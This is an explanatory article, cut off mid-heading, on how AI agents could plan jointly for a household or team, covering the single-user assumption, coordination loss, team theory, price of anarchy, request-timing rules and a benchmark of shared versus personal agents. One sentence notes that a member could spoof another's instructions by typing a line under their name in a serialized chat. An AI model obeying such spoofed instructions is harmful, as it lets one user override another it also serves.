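# How AI agents can serve a household or team as a group instead of one request at a time

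## What it means for an AI agent to serve a group

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that takes a request in ordinary language and carries out the steps on its own, such as reading mail, searching the web, booking appointments and writing to people. Most agents work for one person at a time. Households and teams use them anyway, and many of their requests concern other members, such as who drives, when to meet or what to cook. An agent serves a group when it treats these requests as parts of something the members are doing together and looks for the set of actions that works best for all of them, not just the best reply to the person who wrote last.

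Suppose Ana, Ben and their 15-year-old daughter Chloe have one car. On Thursday evening, each of them writes to the same assistant about Saturday. Ben wants the earliest appointment at the garage because the brakes squeal. Chloe asks how to get to her handball match across town by 11:00. Ana asks when the big supermarket is quietest, because her mother is coming to dinner.

The assistant serves each of them well individually. It books Ben in for 10:00, and the car will be ready at 1:00. It tells Chloe that the bus takes over an hour and the drive takes 25 minutes, so she should get a lift and leave at 10:30. It advises Ana to drive over at 10:30 too, before the lunchtime rush.

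Each answer is reasonable on its own, but together they would need the car to be in three places at once. Ben's answer leaves out that his daughter needs the car that morning, and that the garage also had a 2:00 slot, which would have suited him just as well. Chloe's answer assumes a lift that nobody has promised. Ana's leaves out that the supermarket is five minutes from the sports hall. The solution is easy with all these facts together, though none of the three knew enough to ask for it. Ana drives Chloe to the match, shops while Chloe plays and brings her home, and Ben takes the car to the garage at 2:00.

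A principal is a person whose wishes and instructions an agent is meant to act on. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines the word similarly, and adds that the agent may also represent a principal's authority or draw on a principal's resources. A bystander is someone who isn't a principal but is affected by the agent's actions, as Ana's mother is on Saturday. Whether someone is a bystander doesn't depend on how much they have at stake. If only Ana and Ben had accounts, Chloe would be a bystander even though the plan decides whether she plays.

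On Thursday, the assistant provided per-request service, meaning that it handled each request separately and as well as possible for the member who made it. The family needed a joint plan, a set of actions by several people that are meant to fit together and serve a shared aim. The coordination loss is the difference in value between the best joint plan and the plan the group actually gets.

A group can set up AI agents in two basic ways. A shared agent (some papers call it a "coordinator") receives every member's requests and acts for all of them. Personal agents each act for one member and may be able to message one another. Neither arrangement guarantees a joint plan. In the example, a single assistant received all three messages but answered as if it were working for three unrelated people.

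### Common aims and shared resources

Ana wants Chloe to get to her match, and the whole family wants the dinner to happen. If Ana, Ben and Chloe were instead flatmates who shared the car and hardly spoke, each would just want the car at a certain hour, and a booking sheet on the fridge would serve them about as well as an AI agent. A rough test is whether one member would mind if another member's part of the plan fell through and left the car free. Ana would mind, whereas a flatmate would be pleased to have the car.

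The distinction between sharing a resource and sharing an aim matters most for what an agent should do with information. An agent should pass as little information as possible between people who merely share a resource. Chen and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which two people ran the same application in separate sessions on a shared cloud server, and the sessions relied on a common cache (a store of recent data) that did not distinguish between them. The two users have no common aim and may not know of each other, so serving them well means keeping their information separate. Members of a group with a common aim have a reason to pool what they know, such as the free slot at 2:00.

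Most real groups share some aims but not others. The family shares an aim about dinner, but that doesn't entitle Ben to read Chloe's chat history, and colleagues building a product together still compete for the good meeting room. So it is probably better to ask whether a given task has a common aim than whether a given set of people is a group.

### Why models lean toward one user

Language models learn in training to serve whoever is typing. Researchers call this design the single-user assumption, in which everything the assistant does is organized around one person's instructions, memory and authority. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trace it to the format of the data and the goals of training in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*.

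A chat model receives a list of messages, each labeled with a role: "system" for the developer's standing instructions, "user" for what the person typed, and "assistant" for the model's own replies. There is only one user label, and although some formats add roles such as "developer", these don't distinguish one end user from another. Yang and colleagues compare this format with two ways of including more people, shown here with the family's Saturday.

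| Format | Roles in the message list | Where the family's requests go |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single user | system, user, assistant | Ben's request stands alone; Ana's and Chloe's are in other conversations |
| Several users, serialized | system, user, assistant | All three requests sit inside one user message, with each name written into the text |
| Several users, native | system, a separate role for each user, assistant | Each request has a role of its own |

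Yang and colleagues had to use the serialized format in their tests because none of the interfaces they evaluated offered native roles. They marked who was speaking with a sentence ("Ben says"), a name followed by a colon, or tags around the text. A name in the text is weaker than a role because the model has to work out from the wording who wants what. Unless the application guards against it, Ben could also cancel Chloe's lift by typing a line that starts with her name.

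Training then builds on the format. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to produce replies like those in example conversations, so it learns what a good reply looks like given one context with one person in it. In the next stage, learning from human feedback, raters compare replies, and developers turn those comparisons into a reward and train the model to earn more of it. The reward is typically a single number.

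An agent could reply to Ben by booking the 10:00 slot or by asking whether anyone else needs the car on Saturday morning. A rater who sees only Ben's conversation will probably prefer the booking, which is what Ben asked for, and the score won't reflect Chloe's missed match. A rater who saw all three conversations would do better, but would still have to combine Ben's gain and Chloe's loss into one number, which doesn't show who gained and who lost.

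The contrast can be put in symbols. An agent with one principal picks the action *a* with the highest utility *u(a)*, where utility is a score for how good the action is for that person. With several principals there is a separate utility *U* for each of them, and in the formulation of Yang and colleagues the agent should pick the action that maximizes the weighted sum

*w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a)*

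within the limits set by rules about whose instructions take precedence and who may see what. The weights *w* determine how much each person counts. Ordinary training does not supply them, and Yang and colleagues treat them as given from outside. They suggest that a model with no rule for settling conflicts may side with the most assertive wording, or with the role that turns up most often.

This argument seems good, but it rests on how developers build models rather than on an experiment that tests causes. Yang and colleagues did test 26 models on simulated users, and the models often failed to prioritize consistently when users disagreed. Attributing those failures to the single user role would require a comparison with a model trained on native roles. The single-user assumption is also a default that developers can change, for example by writing in the system message that the assistant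 works for a family of three and should check each request against the others.

### How far assistants already reach beyond one person

Assistants built for one person often involve other people, and Chen and colleagues reviewed research on how this happens. They searched five databases for work published between January 2022 and September 2026, screened 3,470 records, and added ten studies found by other routes, for a total of 58. Of these, 38 appeared in 2026. They then counted 118 risk cases, meaning the smallest traceable instances in which a single-user assistant came to involve another person and a risk followed from it. The source studies had their own evidence for 94 of these cases, from experiments, interviews or benchmarks, and the other 24 rest on argument.

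The review sorts the ways in which other people get drawn in into five pathways:

- Several people use the same assistant, at once or in turn. This covers the family on Thursday evening, and also friends who share a login.
- One person's assistant deals with other people or with their agents, for example when it negotiates a price or asks a colleague for a file.
- People with separate accounts depend on the same hidden machinery, like the two strangers with the common cache.
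- Information about someone who doesn't use the assistant comes in through the mail, calendar or documents of someone who does.
- Microphones and cameras pick up whoever is nearby.

There is little evidence about households. Six cases involved households and families, compared with 31 in companies and other organizations and 25 in personal assistance and outside communication. One recurring household problem is that an assistant confuses household members and applies one person's history or preferences to another, which matters when, for example, people in the same home want different temperatures.

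Chen and colleagues left out studies with no identifiable risk and studies of assistants that were never organized around one user, so there may be more research on families than the six cases suggest. These exclusions also mean the review can't show how often shared use goes well.

Tested remedies are scarce as well. Only 32 of the 118 cases came with an implemented response, while 70 came with a proposal and 16 with nothing. The shortage is worst for the family's kind of problem. The coordination failures in the review include group itineraries that left out individual members' preferences, and scheduling agents that committed to a plan before checking that everyone was free. Chen and colleagues found only one kind of implemented response to such failures, in which an assistant notices that it lacks some context and asks another participant's assistant for it. That would help with the free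 slot at 2:00, but not if Ben and Chloe both insisted on 10:00. Across all the studies, they found no demonstrated mechanism that reliably turns several people's preferences into a final plan that is both feasible and fair.

### What companies offer at the end of 2026

Google has gone furthest toward an agent for a household. Its assistant CC began in late 2025 as a tool for one person. Google Labs' *CC* page describes an agent that connects to the user's Gmail, Calendar and Drive and sends a personalized briefing every morning. *The new CC, an AI agent built for families* (Shane, 2026) announced a version for groups on September 17, 2026, starting with families and households.

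The main change in the new version of Google's CC agent is that it works from its own Google account (Oberoi, 2026, *This Google AI experiment wants to become your family’s unpaid intern*). Up to six people can share things with it as they would with a friend, and it reads only what they choose to share. Parents can have the school's emails forwarded automatically, and members can send it receipts, PDFs or calendar invitations. CC uses this material to write a shared daily brief and add dates and chores to a family calendar or task list. It also fills in permission slips and draws up weekly meal plans, asking for any details it lacks. It doesn't submit forms or make payments by itself.

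By the definitions above, CC is a shared agent, and a meal plan for a household is a small joint plan. CC would solve at least half of Saturday's problem. If Ben forwarded his garage booking and Chloe forwarded her match, both would appear in one calendar, where the family could see the clash. Oberoi's account doesn't suggest that CC would then propose 2:00 instead, or weigh Ben's convenience against Chloe's. If Chloe forgot to forward the match, the privacy rule, though sensible, would leave CC with no way to detect it. For now, CC is an early experiment for people in the United States.

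OpenAI tried a looser approach and later dropped it. *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) presented a feature that let people invite up to twenty others into one conversation with ChatGPT, for example to plan a trip or find a restaurant that suited everyone. ChatGPT followed the conversation and decided when to reply. It didn't use members' personal memories in these chats or form new ones from them, so a new chat would have started with no memory of earlier ones. Billing was still built around single users, with each reply going to one member, whose subscription determined the choice of models and whose usage limit the reply counted against.

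In ChatGPT's group chat, the model could see everyone's messages, and any planning depended on what members asked for. The feature lasted less than a year. According to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, nobody could create or join a group chat from July 9, 2026, and existing chats were to become read-only. OpenAI said it wanted to keep the product simple, though it still wants ChatGPT to become more collaborative. Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (2025) mentions a startup with a similar idea, Continua, whose assistant joins the group chats people already have.

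OpenAI's newer group features are mainly for work. In September 2026, OpenAI launched Space, where people and AI edit the same documents. Space is for subscribers to the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, according to *ChatGPT’s new Space wants to replace the copy-paste dance with Google Docs* (Keverenge, 2026). *OpenAI 推出 ChatGPT 资料空间等 AI 协同工具* (杨, 2026), a report from the Chinese technology site DoNews, describes two more features for Business and Enterprise customers. Teams can set up recurring tasks, such as a weekly progress report, with instructions that all members can edit. They can also call on ChatGPT during discussions in the workplace chat programs Slack and Microsoft Teams.

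A task with jointly edited instructions does, to a modest extent, have the team as its principal, though the members still have to agree on the instructions. Individual subscribers get less. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, when one of them shares a scheduled task, the recipient can customize it and schedule an independent copy. If Ana sent Ben her task for checking the handball fixtures and he scheduled a copy, there would be two unconnected tasks.

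The products the largest companies promote hardest are personal agents. OpenAI calls its version dots, and *Introducing dots* describes them as "an extension of you", though OpenAI also offers specialist dots for organizations. In *Vibe Check*, Shipper (2026) describes trying one for several days before the launch. While he was rescheduling a flight, his dot warned him that the new time would conflict with a meeting request he hadn't read yet. The family needed the same kind of cross-checking, but across three people's commitments instead of one person's.

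A dot may also change other people's schedules. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2026, includes an everyday example in which a dot spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event the user is organizing and helps rearrange the shifts. The organizer is the principal, and the volunteers whose shifts change are bystanders unless the organizer asks them.

Meta's agent Muse follows the same pattern. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as a private, personal agent that helps people meet their goals. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) reports that it is only for people aged 18 and over. Ana and Ben could each have one, but Chloe could not, so she would get to her match only if one of her parents remembered to mention it.

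## What is lost when each request is answered separately

To put a number on coordination loss, someone first has to give each plan a value. Here that is the sum of what the plan is worth to each member, with zero for a member who ends up with nothing. If the best joint plan is worth *B* and the actual one *V*, the loss is

*L = B − V*

and *L / B* gives the loss as a share of the best joint plan.

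Adding up members' scores assumes that a point means as much to Ana as to Chloe. The share also depends on where the scale starts. If every plan were worth ten points more for reasons unrelated to the car, *L* would stay the same and the share would shrink. The sensible zero is the outside option, which is what members would have if nobody made a plan.

### One car and two slots

On another Saturday, the car can make one trip in the morning and one in the afternoon. The trips have these values:

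| Member | Trip | Morning | Afternoon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Errand | 6 | 5 |
| Ben | Clinic | 8 | no use |
| Chloe | Match | no use | 7 |

Ana's errand is next door to the match, so she and Chloe could share the afternoon.

Suppose an agent works first come, first served. It gives each member the best slot still free, and counts a slot as full once somebody has it because it never compares destinations. There are six possible orders:

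| Order of requests | Morning | Afternoon | No car | Total | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana, Ben, Chloe | Ana | Chloe | Ben | 13 | 7 (35%) |
| Ana, Chloe, Ben | Ana | Chloe | Ben | 13 | 7 (35%) |
| Chloe, Ana, Ben | Ana | Chloe | Ben | 13 | 7 (35%) |
| Ben, Ana, Chloe | Ben | Ana | Chloe | 13 | 7 (35%) |
| Ben, Chloe, Ana | Ben | Chloe | Ana | 15 | 5 (25%) |
| Chloe, Ben, Ana | Ben | Chloe | Ana | 15 | 5 (25%) |

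The best joint plan gives Ben the morning and sends Ana and Chloe off together in the afternoon, for 8 + 5 + 7 = 20 points. No order of separate requests reaches that total. If all six orders are equally likely, the family loses, on average, a little under a third of those points. Ana gets one point less than she would with the morning to herself, and the higher total (20 instead of 13) doesn't show whether that is fair to her.

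### Plans that no single change improves

The economist Jacob Marschak introduced this kind of problem, called a team problem, in 1955, according to *A Class of Team Problems with Discrete Action Spaces* (de Waal and van Schuppen, 2000). Several people make separate decisions, often with different information, and receive one common reward. Since they all want the same thing, any loss comes from what they don't know or from choices that don't fit together.

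*Influence Diagrams for Team Decision Analysis* (Detwarasiti and Shachter, 2005) adapts an example from Marschak and Radner's 1972 book on teams. A shipyard has an efficient new dock and a less efficient old one. One manager sells ships in the West and another in the East. Each is offered a price for one ship and has to accept or refuse without knowing what the other was offered.

Suppose the western price is high and the eastern price is low. With the docks as they are, the western ship alone would earn the firm 11 and the eastern ship alone would earn 1. If both managers accept their offers, the firm loses 3, because one of the ships has to go into the old dock. If both prices are high, the firm does best to build only the eastern ship, which would earn 19, so the western manager should refuse the same offer she should have accepted in the first case. She can't tell from her own negotiation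 which case she is in, because the western price is high in both.

Team theory therefore looks for good rules, such as "accept if the price is high", and not only for good single decisions. Each member *i* sees some information *yᵢ* and follows a rule *γᵢ* that turns it into an action. The team's expected payoff *J(γ₁, …, γₙ)* depends on all the rules together. Two definitions of "best" are possible:

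- A set of rules is team-optimal if no other set gives a higher *J*.
- A set of rules is person-by-person optimal if no member can raise *J* by changing their own rule while everyone else keeps theirs.

Every team-optimal set is also person-by-person optimal, but a person-by-person optimal set may not be team-optimal, as the car example shows. In the 13-point plan, Ana has the morning and Chloe the afternoon. Moving only Ana to the afternoon lowers the total to 12. Ben can't have the morning while Ana has the car, and the afternoon is no use to him. Chloe has no use for the morning, and leaving her or Ana at home would lower the total. An agent that tried to improve the plan one person at a time would therefore change nothing. If it moved Ana to the afternoon and gave Ben the morning, Ana would lose one point and Ben would gain eight, bringing the total to 20.

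The other plans in the table are easier to repair. When Ana has no car, she can join Chloe, and when Chloe has none, she can join Ana. Either change gives 20 points. So an agent that looked for a spare seat after taking all the bookings would fix the three orders in which Ben asks before Ana, but none of the three in which Ana asks before Ben.

Sometimes improving one person's part at a time is enough. In a static team, nobody's information depends on what another member has done. Radner proved in 1962 that in a class of static teams with smooth, strictly convex (bowl-shaped) costs, the only person-by-person optimum is also the team optimum, as Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues (2015) explain in *On the Existence of Optimal Policies*.

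For example, suppose Ana and Ben are carrying food home for a dinner that needs six kilos. Ana carries *a* kilos, Ben carries *b*, and both want to minimize *(a + b − 6)² + a² + b²*, which counts both the shortfall and the effort. If Ben carries nothing, Ana's best choice is 3. Ben's best response is then 1.5, and Ana's is 2.25. If they keep adjusting this way, they approach 2 each, which is also the best they can do together.

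Each condition matters:

- Smoothness rules out creases in the bowl. If Ana and Ben have both agreed to arrive at 7:00 but would both prefer 6:00, neither gains by arriving at 6:00 alone. The cost of missing each other can be convex and still leave them stuck, because it has a sharp edge where their times are equal.
- Convexity needs choices that can vary gradually. Nobody can have 40% of the morning slot. De Waal and van Schuppen point out that the best whole-number solution can lie arbitrarily far from the best fractional one.
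- If one member's action affects what another member sees, the problem is no longer static. Gupta and colleagues cite a famous counterexample by Hans Witsenhausen, which looks simple and has proved very hard to solve.

De Waal and van Schuppen propose multimodularity, a substitute for convexity that works for whole numbers. For a class of two-person teams, they show how to tell from a person-by-person optimum in which direction to look for the team optimum. But nothing guarantees that the values of many household choices, such as who takes the car or which evening to keep free, are multimodular. An agent looking for the best plan should therefore be ready to change what two or more people do at once.

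### Self-interest and the price of anarchy

Team theory assumes that everyone wants the same thing. A separate line of research assumes that people each look after themselves, and measures how much worse off this leaves the group. *Worst-case equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 1999) proposed using the ratio between the worst Nash equilibrium and the best possible outcome for the group. A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Papadimitriou later named the ratio the price of anarchy. A ratio of 1 means that self-interest leaves the group no worse off.

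*When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) credits the standard example to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. Many drivers want to get from one town to another, and there are two roads. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes *x* hours, where *x* is the fraction of drivers who use it. The narrow road never takes longer than an hour, so every selfish driver chooses it, and the trip takes everyone an hour.

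If a planner sent a fraction *x* down the narrow road instead, the average time would be

*x · x + (1 − x) · 1*

which is lowest at *x* = ½. Half the drivers would then take an hour and half would take 30 minutes, for an average of three quarters of an hour. The price of anarchy is 1 ÷ ¾ = 4/3.

A driver who joins the narrow road considers the time it will take, *x*, but ignores the delay to everyone already on it, which adds up to another *x*. The driver therefore adds 2*x* to the group's total travel time, so once half the drivers are on the narrow road, the next one should take the wide road. Ana's choice has the same structure, because she gains one point by taking the morning instead of the afternoon, while Ben loses eight.

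Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that 4/3 is the worst ratio in any road network, however complicated, as long as the time on each road rises linearly with traffic. Their proof builds up the full traffic in two halves:

1. Start from the selfish pattern and halve the traffic on every road. This turns out to be the best possible way to route half the traffic, and it costs at least a quarter of the selfish total.
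2. Add the other half. At the halved pattern, the full cost to the group of one more driver equals the travel time that selfish drivers face in the original pattern. So the second half costs at least half the selfish total, however the planner routes it.
3. Together these make three quarters, so no plan can cost less than three quarters of the selfish outcome.

The ratio depends heavily on the linear condition. If the narrow road takes *x*¹⁰ hours, so that it stays fast until it is nearly full and then jams, the ratio is about 3.5, and it grows without limit as the power increases. The ratio may be lower in real cities. *When is selfish routing bad?* cites an estimate of 1.11 to 1.22 for a quantity that is an upper limit on Singapore's price of anarchy.

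More options don't necessarily help either. In a network that Dietrich Braess devised in 1968, adding a road that takes no time to travel lengthens every driver's trip from an hour and a half to two hours when each driver picks their own fastest route.

The family's car gives a higher ratio than Pigou's roads. Suppose each member is selfish, everyone knows about the shared trip, and nobody can take a slot away from someone who has it. Then the 13-point plan with Ana in the morning and the 20-point plan are both equilibria. The price of anarchy, which is the worst equilibrium's total divided by the best possible total, is 20/13, or about 1.54.

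### Agents that never see the other requests

When an agent answers Ana without knowing about Ben, the result can be the same 13 points that selfishness would produce, even though neither Ana nor the agent is selfish. In *Coordination mechanisms*, Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Nanavati distinguish three reasons a system can fall short of its best outcome. The price of anarchy measures the effect of selfish participants failing to coordinate. The competitive ratio measures the effect of missing information, by comparing a method that has to act as requests arrive with one that knows them all in advance. The approximation ratio measures the effect of limited computing power. When a family shares an aim, the loss from answering each request separately is mostly the kind that the competitive ratio measures.

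A bound on the price of anarchy doesn't protect against missing information. Roughgarden (2015) notes in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* that such bounds are meaningful only if participants reach an equilibrium. He extends many of them to people who keep adjusting their choices in response to experience, but that extension doesn't cover an agent that answers once and never learns what the others did.

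A small change to Pigou's example shows how much missing information can matter. Let the narrow road take 2*x* hours. The best plan puts a quarter of the drivers on it, for an average trip of 0.875 hours. Selfish drivers who can see the traffic use the narrow road until half of them are on it and both roads take an hour, which is 14% longer than the best average. Now suppose each driver follows a navigation agent that has data only on how fast the roads are when empty. They all take the narrow road and need two hours, more than twice the best average.

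The two causes need different remedies. Selfish participants need a reason to choose differently, such as a toll or a rule about who goes first. Christodoulou and colleagues study such rules for selfish users who each choose one of *m* identical machines for a job. Without a good rule, the worst-case ratio grows with the number of machines. If every machine takes its largest jobs first, with tiny delays to break ties, the ratio is at most 4/3. A family rule that medical trips come first would stop a selfish Ana from holding on to the morning, but it wouldn't help if the agent never found out that Ben had an appointment.

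One way to tell the causes apart is to pass on the missing fact. If Ana hears about the clinic and gladly moves to the afternoon, the problem was a lack of information, but if she keeps the morning, it was self-interest.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes how many users' assistants can overload one shared online service, and *Worse Together* (Paliskara and Namchittai, 2026) measured losses among agents that each served a different user. Groups of agents can also fail because their members respond too similarly. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports that identical inputs led groups to waste capacity, and that giving each agent a different random number reduced the waste.

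### Where the loss comes from

Scarcity causes conflicts, but it isn't a coordination loss. With a car each, Ana, Ben and Chloe would get 6 + 8 + 7 = 21 points. The best joint plan with one car gets 20, so having only one car loses them one point, which no agent can recover by planning. The 13-point plans lose another seven points, which the best joint plan would have kept.

Much of the gap comes from missed chances to share trips. If Ana and Chloe couldn't travel together, the best plan would be worth 15 points. An agent that never looks for shared trips can't do better than that, so it loses at least five points whatever order the requests come in, and in some orders it loses two more.

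There is no single correct way to divide the loss between sharing and order, such as five points for sharing and two for order, because fixing one source of loss can make another matter more. Suppose the agent looks for shared trips but still serves people in order. It then reaches 20 points whenever Ben asks before Ana, but 13 whenever Ana asks first, because she takes the morning for one extra point. Order now makes a difference of seven points.

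An order effect does lasting harm only if the agent can't undo its earlier commitment. If Ana's morning appointment is only a calendar entry, the agent can rearrange the day when Ben writes. If she has paid a deposit worth three points, moving her still gains the family four. But if moving her would lose more than the seven points it gains, the loss from booking her early is permanent. The premature scheduling commitments that Chen and colleagues found carry this risk.

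Duplicated work can cause a loss even when nothing is scarce. Suppose Ana and Ben each ask the agent to order a cake for Ana's mother. One cake is worth 10 points to the family and costs 4, for a net gain of 6. A second cake adds only its cost, so two orders reduce the gain to 2. It would be worse if Ana and Ben each assumed the other had ordered, because the family would then have no cake and lose the full gain of 6.

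### When separate answers lose nothing

Per-request service is perfectly good when members' requests don't affect one another. In symbols, the value of a plan has to split into separate parts,

*V(a₁, …, aₙ) = v₁(a₁) + … + vₙ(aₙ)*

where *aᵢ* is what the agent does for member *i*, and every combination of actions has to be possible. Picking the best action for each member then also gives the highest sum. Chloe's question about her math homework and Ben's question about his taxes fit this description, as do a great many other things people ask an agent.

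Enough slack has the same effect. With a second car, all three members would get their preferred slot whatever the order of their requests, for a total of 21 points. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) shows a similar pattern for Pigou's roads as traffic grows. In light traffic the ratio is exactly 1, because the narrow road is so fast that even a planner would send everyone down it. The ratio starts to rise at the traffic level where a planner would begin using the other road, reaches 4/3 at twice that level, and then falls back toward 1. The fall is a little misleading, because in heavy traffic the total time lost stays constant and only its share of total travel time shrinks. This is a good reason to report a loss both as an amount and as a ratio.

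Requests can also affect one another without causing any loss. Roughgarden and Tardos show that if the travel time on every road is directly proportional to its traffic, drivers who each choose their own fastest route already minimize total travel time. Adding the delay a driver causes others to the driver's own travel time doubles the figure for every road, so the comparison between routes doesn't change. When requests share a resource, an agent therefore has reason to check for a better joint plan, but there may not be one.

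### When to hold requests and plan them together

Joint planning has costs of its own. Members wait longer for an answer, the agent interrupts them with questions, and the planning takes computation.

Computation is the smallest of these difficulties for a family. Ana could have the car in the morning, in the afternoon or not at all, and Ben and Chloe could each have it for one useful slot or not at all, which makes 12 combinations to check. Ten colleagues with five options each would have almost ten million. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* starts from John Tsitsiklis and Michael Athans's proof that the general team problem is NP-hard, which means no shortcut is likely to work for every case. For large teams, an agent will often have to settle for a good plan rather than the best one.

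Deciding how long to wait is harder. Researchers have studied this question most closely in matching markets, such as kidney exchanges and ride-hailing, where people arrive over time and a platform pairs them up. The platform can match people immediately (greedy matching), collect them and match them in batches, or hold each person until just before they would leave (patient matching).

*Dynamic Matching Market Design* (2014) presents a model in which waiting to match people, instead of matching them as soon as possible, can greatly reduce the number who leave unmatched. If people have about *d* possible partners on average, the number who leave unmatched under patient matching is at most roughly *(d + 1)e^(−d/2)* times the number under greedy matching. For *d* = 10, that is about 7% of the greedy number.

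In other models, matching people quickly works better. *Matching in Dynamic Imbalanced Markets* (2018) considers markets where some people are easy to match and others are hard. Greedy matching, which pairs people as soon as possible, is the best policy there as the market grows, and batching makes the hard-to-match people wait longer. *Superiority of Instantaneous Decisions in Thin Dynamic Matching Markets* (2022) points out that patient matching keeps at least half of the participants waiting for as long as they can stay.

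These results are compatible because they measure different things. The results favoring patience measure how many people find a partner, while those favoring speed also count the time people spend waiting. The value of waiting also depends on knowing when people will leave. *Maximizing Efficiency in Dynamic Matching Markets* (2018) simulated kidney exchanges and found that batching did well when people stayed for a fixed time but very poorly when they left at random. These simulations did not penalize waiting.

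Waiting should matter less in a family than in a market such as ride-hailing, where the platform can't predict who will turn up next. The family's agent can see which two people haven't written yet and ask them.

Suppose Ana asks for the car first. The agent knows about Chloe's match and the possible shared trip, but not whether Ben needs the morning. Let *p* be the probability that he does. Giving Ana a firm booking now loses seven points if Ben needs the car and nothing if he doesn't, so the expected loss is 7*p*. The agent has three ways to keep the plan open:

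| What the agent does | Cost | Expected gain over a firm booking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Holds Ana's request until Ben writes or the deadline passes | *c*, the delay for Ana | 7*p* − *c* |
| Asks Ben now | *q*, the interruption | 7*p* − *q* |
| Books the morning for Ana but moves her if necessary | *k*, paid only if she has to move | 7*p* − *kp* |

Suppose the delay would take 1 point from Ana, a question would take 0.2 from Ben, and a change of plan would take 1 from Ana. If Ben needs the car on one Saturday in ten, holding the request gives −0.3, asking gives 0.5, and the movable booking gives 0.6, so the agent should make the movable booking. If he needs it every other Saturday, holding gives 2.5, asking gives 3.3, and the movable booking gives 3.0, so the agent should ask.

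This suggests a general rule. An agent should answer at once if a request doesn't affect anything that other members use or are working on. Otherwise, it should look for the least troublesome way to keep the plan open, and use it if the trouble is smaller than the expected coordination loss from settling the matter now. Holding requests without telling anyone will often cause the most trouble. It makes sense mainly when a commitment is hard to undo, others are likely to write soon, and asking them would be a nuisance or wouldn't produce an answer.

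This rule depends on *p*, which an agent may have little basis for estimating. *When to Match* (Liu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) offers a rule for markets that doesn't require a forecast. A platform adds up the cost of waiting since the last match and makes the next one when the total reaches a set proportion of what a match would cost at that moment. The cost of a match falls as more people join the pool, so the platform waits longer in quiet periods and acts sooner in busy ones.

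With the proportion set to one, the total cost is at most twice that of a planner who knows every future arrival, if equal numbers of each type of participant arrive. No other rule that works without forecasts or randomness can guarantee a smaller factor, and matching immediately or at a fixed threshold can do arbitrarily worse. In more ordinary conditions, the rule cut total cost by 3% to 8% compared with the industry's usual method in a game-matching experiment, and cut the average delay by 14.5% compared with the best fixed rule in a food-delivery experiment.

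The guarantee doesn't carry over to a family. In the model of Liu and colleagues, every match involves some loss, even for a planner with perfect foresight. But if Ben turns out not to need the car, such a planner would have given Ana the morning at once and lost nothing. Any loss from delay is then more than twice the smallest possible loss, which is zero. The model also treats people of the same type as interchangeable. Liu and colleagues prove that if individual differences count and can take any form, no rule of this kind has a guarantee.

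A family's agent can still borrow the idea of basing the wait on what is at stake and the harm the delay has already caused, rather than on a fixed timer. It can also use deadlines that a market platform doesn't have. If the clinic needs Ben's confirmation by Thursday evening, there is no point in holding Ana's request until Friday.

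## One shared agent or one agent for each person

Whether a group shares one agent or each member has their own has made a large difference in practice. Paliskara and Namchittai compared the two in four settings, and in all of them groups did worse on average with separate agents, even when the agents could talk to each other. In principle, separate agents could do as well as a shared one if they exchanged everything that mattered. For example, if Ana, Ben and Chloe each had an agent, the three agents could find the same plan for Saturday as a single agent that received all three requests.

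### How the comparison worked

The experiment used 77 scenarios and up to five models: Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra from OpenAI, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max. These models could handle each request on its own, so differences in the results should come mostly from coordination. The scenarios fall into four settings:

- **Computing budget (25 scenarios).** Between 4 and 16 researchers each ask an agent to run a set of jobs overnight. They share a budget of tokens, the units of text that AI services charge for, and it can't cover all the jobs.
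- **Release queue (3 scenarios).** Four people each want a bug fix to go into a software release. Every fix has to pass automated tests, and there isn't time to test them all.
- **Clinic (24 scenarios).** Urgent patients phone a fully booked clinic. To fit one in, an agent has to move a routine appointment, then rebook the patient who lost it and let them know.
- **Group order or booking (25 scenarios).** Between 4 and 16 people share a food order with a spending cap, or a rental whose price they have to split. One of them has made a specific request, such as having only a side dish or paying more than an even share.

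All the scenarios except the three release queues make up a benchmark called MAMUBench.

The study compared a shared agent with two kinds of teams of personal agents: messaging teams, whose agents could write to one another, and silent teams, whose agents couldn't. The computing budget and the release queue also had a solo control, in which one person owned all the work and had one agent. With eight or sixteen researchers on the computing budget, messaging teams scored below both the shared agent and the solo control, so the amount of work alone can't explain their poor results.

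The average results for the two Claude models were as follows:

| Setting and score | Opus 5, shared agent | Opus 5, messaging team | Sonnet 5, shared agent | Sonnet 5, messaging team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing budget: value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible plan | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Release queue: value of released fixes, as a share of the best possible plan | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
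| Clinic, facts in one call: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 83% | 71% | 89% | 85% |
| Clinic, facts spread over several calls: same score | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |
| Group order or booking: the specific request honored | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

Silent teams performed very poorly in two of the settings. On the computing budget, they reached 7% of the best plan with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5, and in the group orders they rarely fulfilled the request.

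For the computing budget, the coordination loss is the percentage of the possible value that was lost. With Opus 5, it was 36% for the shared agent, 70% for the messaging team and 93% for the silent team. Using a single agent roughly halved the loss compared with the messaging team but did not eliminate it.

Most of the people in these scenarios share a resource but not a goal. Patients phoning a clinic don't know each other, and each researcher mainly wants their own jobs done. The group order is most like a family's Saturday. In that case, the shared agent honored the request about twice as often overall as separate agents did. It also did better in the nine scenarios that involved safety, such as a person who had to eat early because of their medication.

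### When nobody sets priorities

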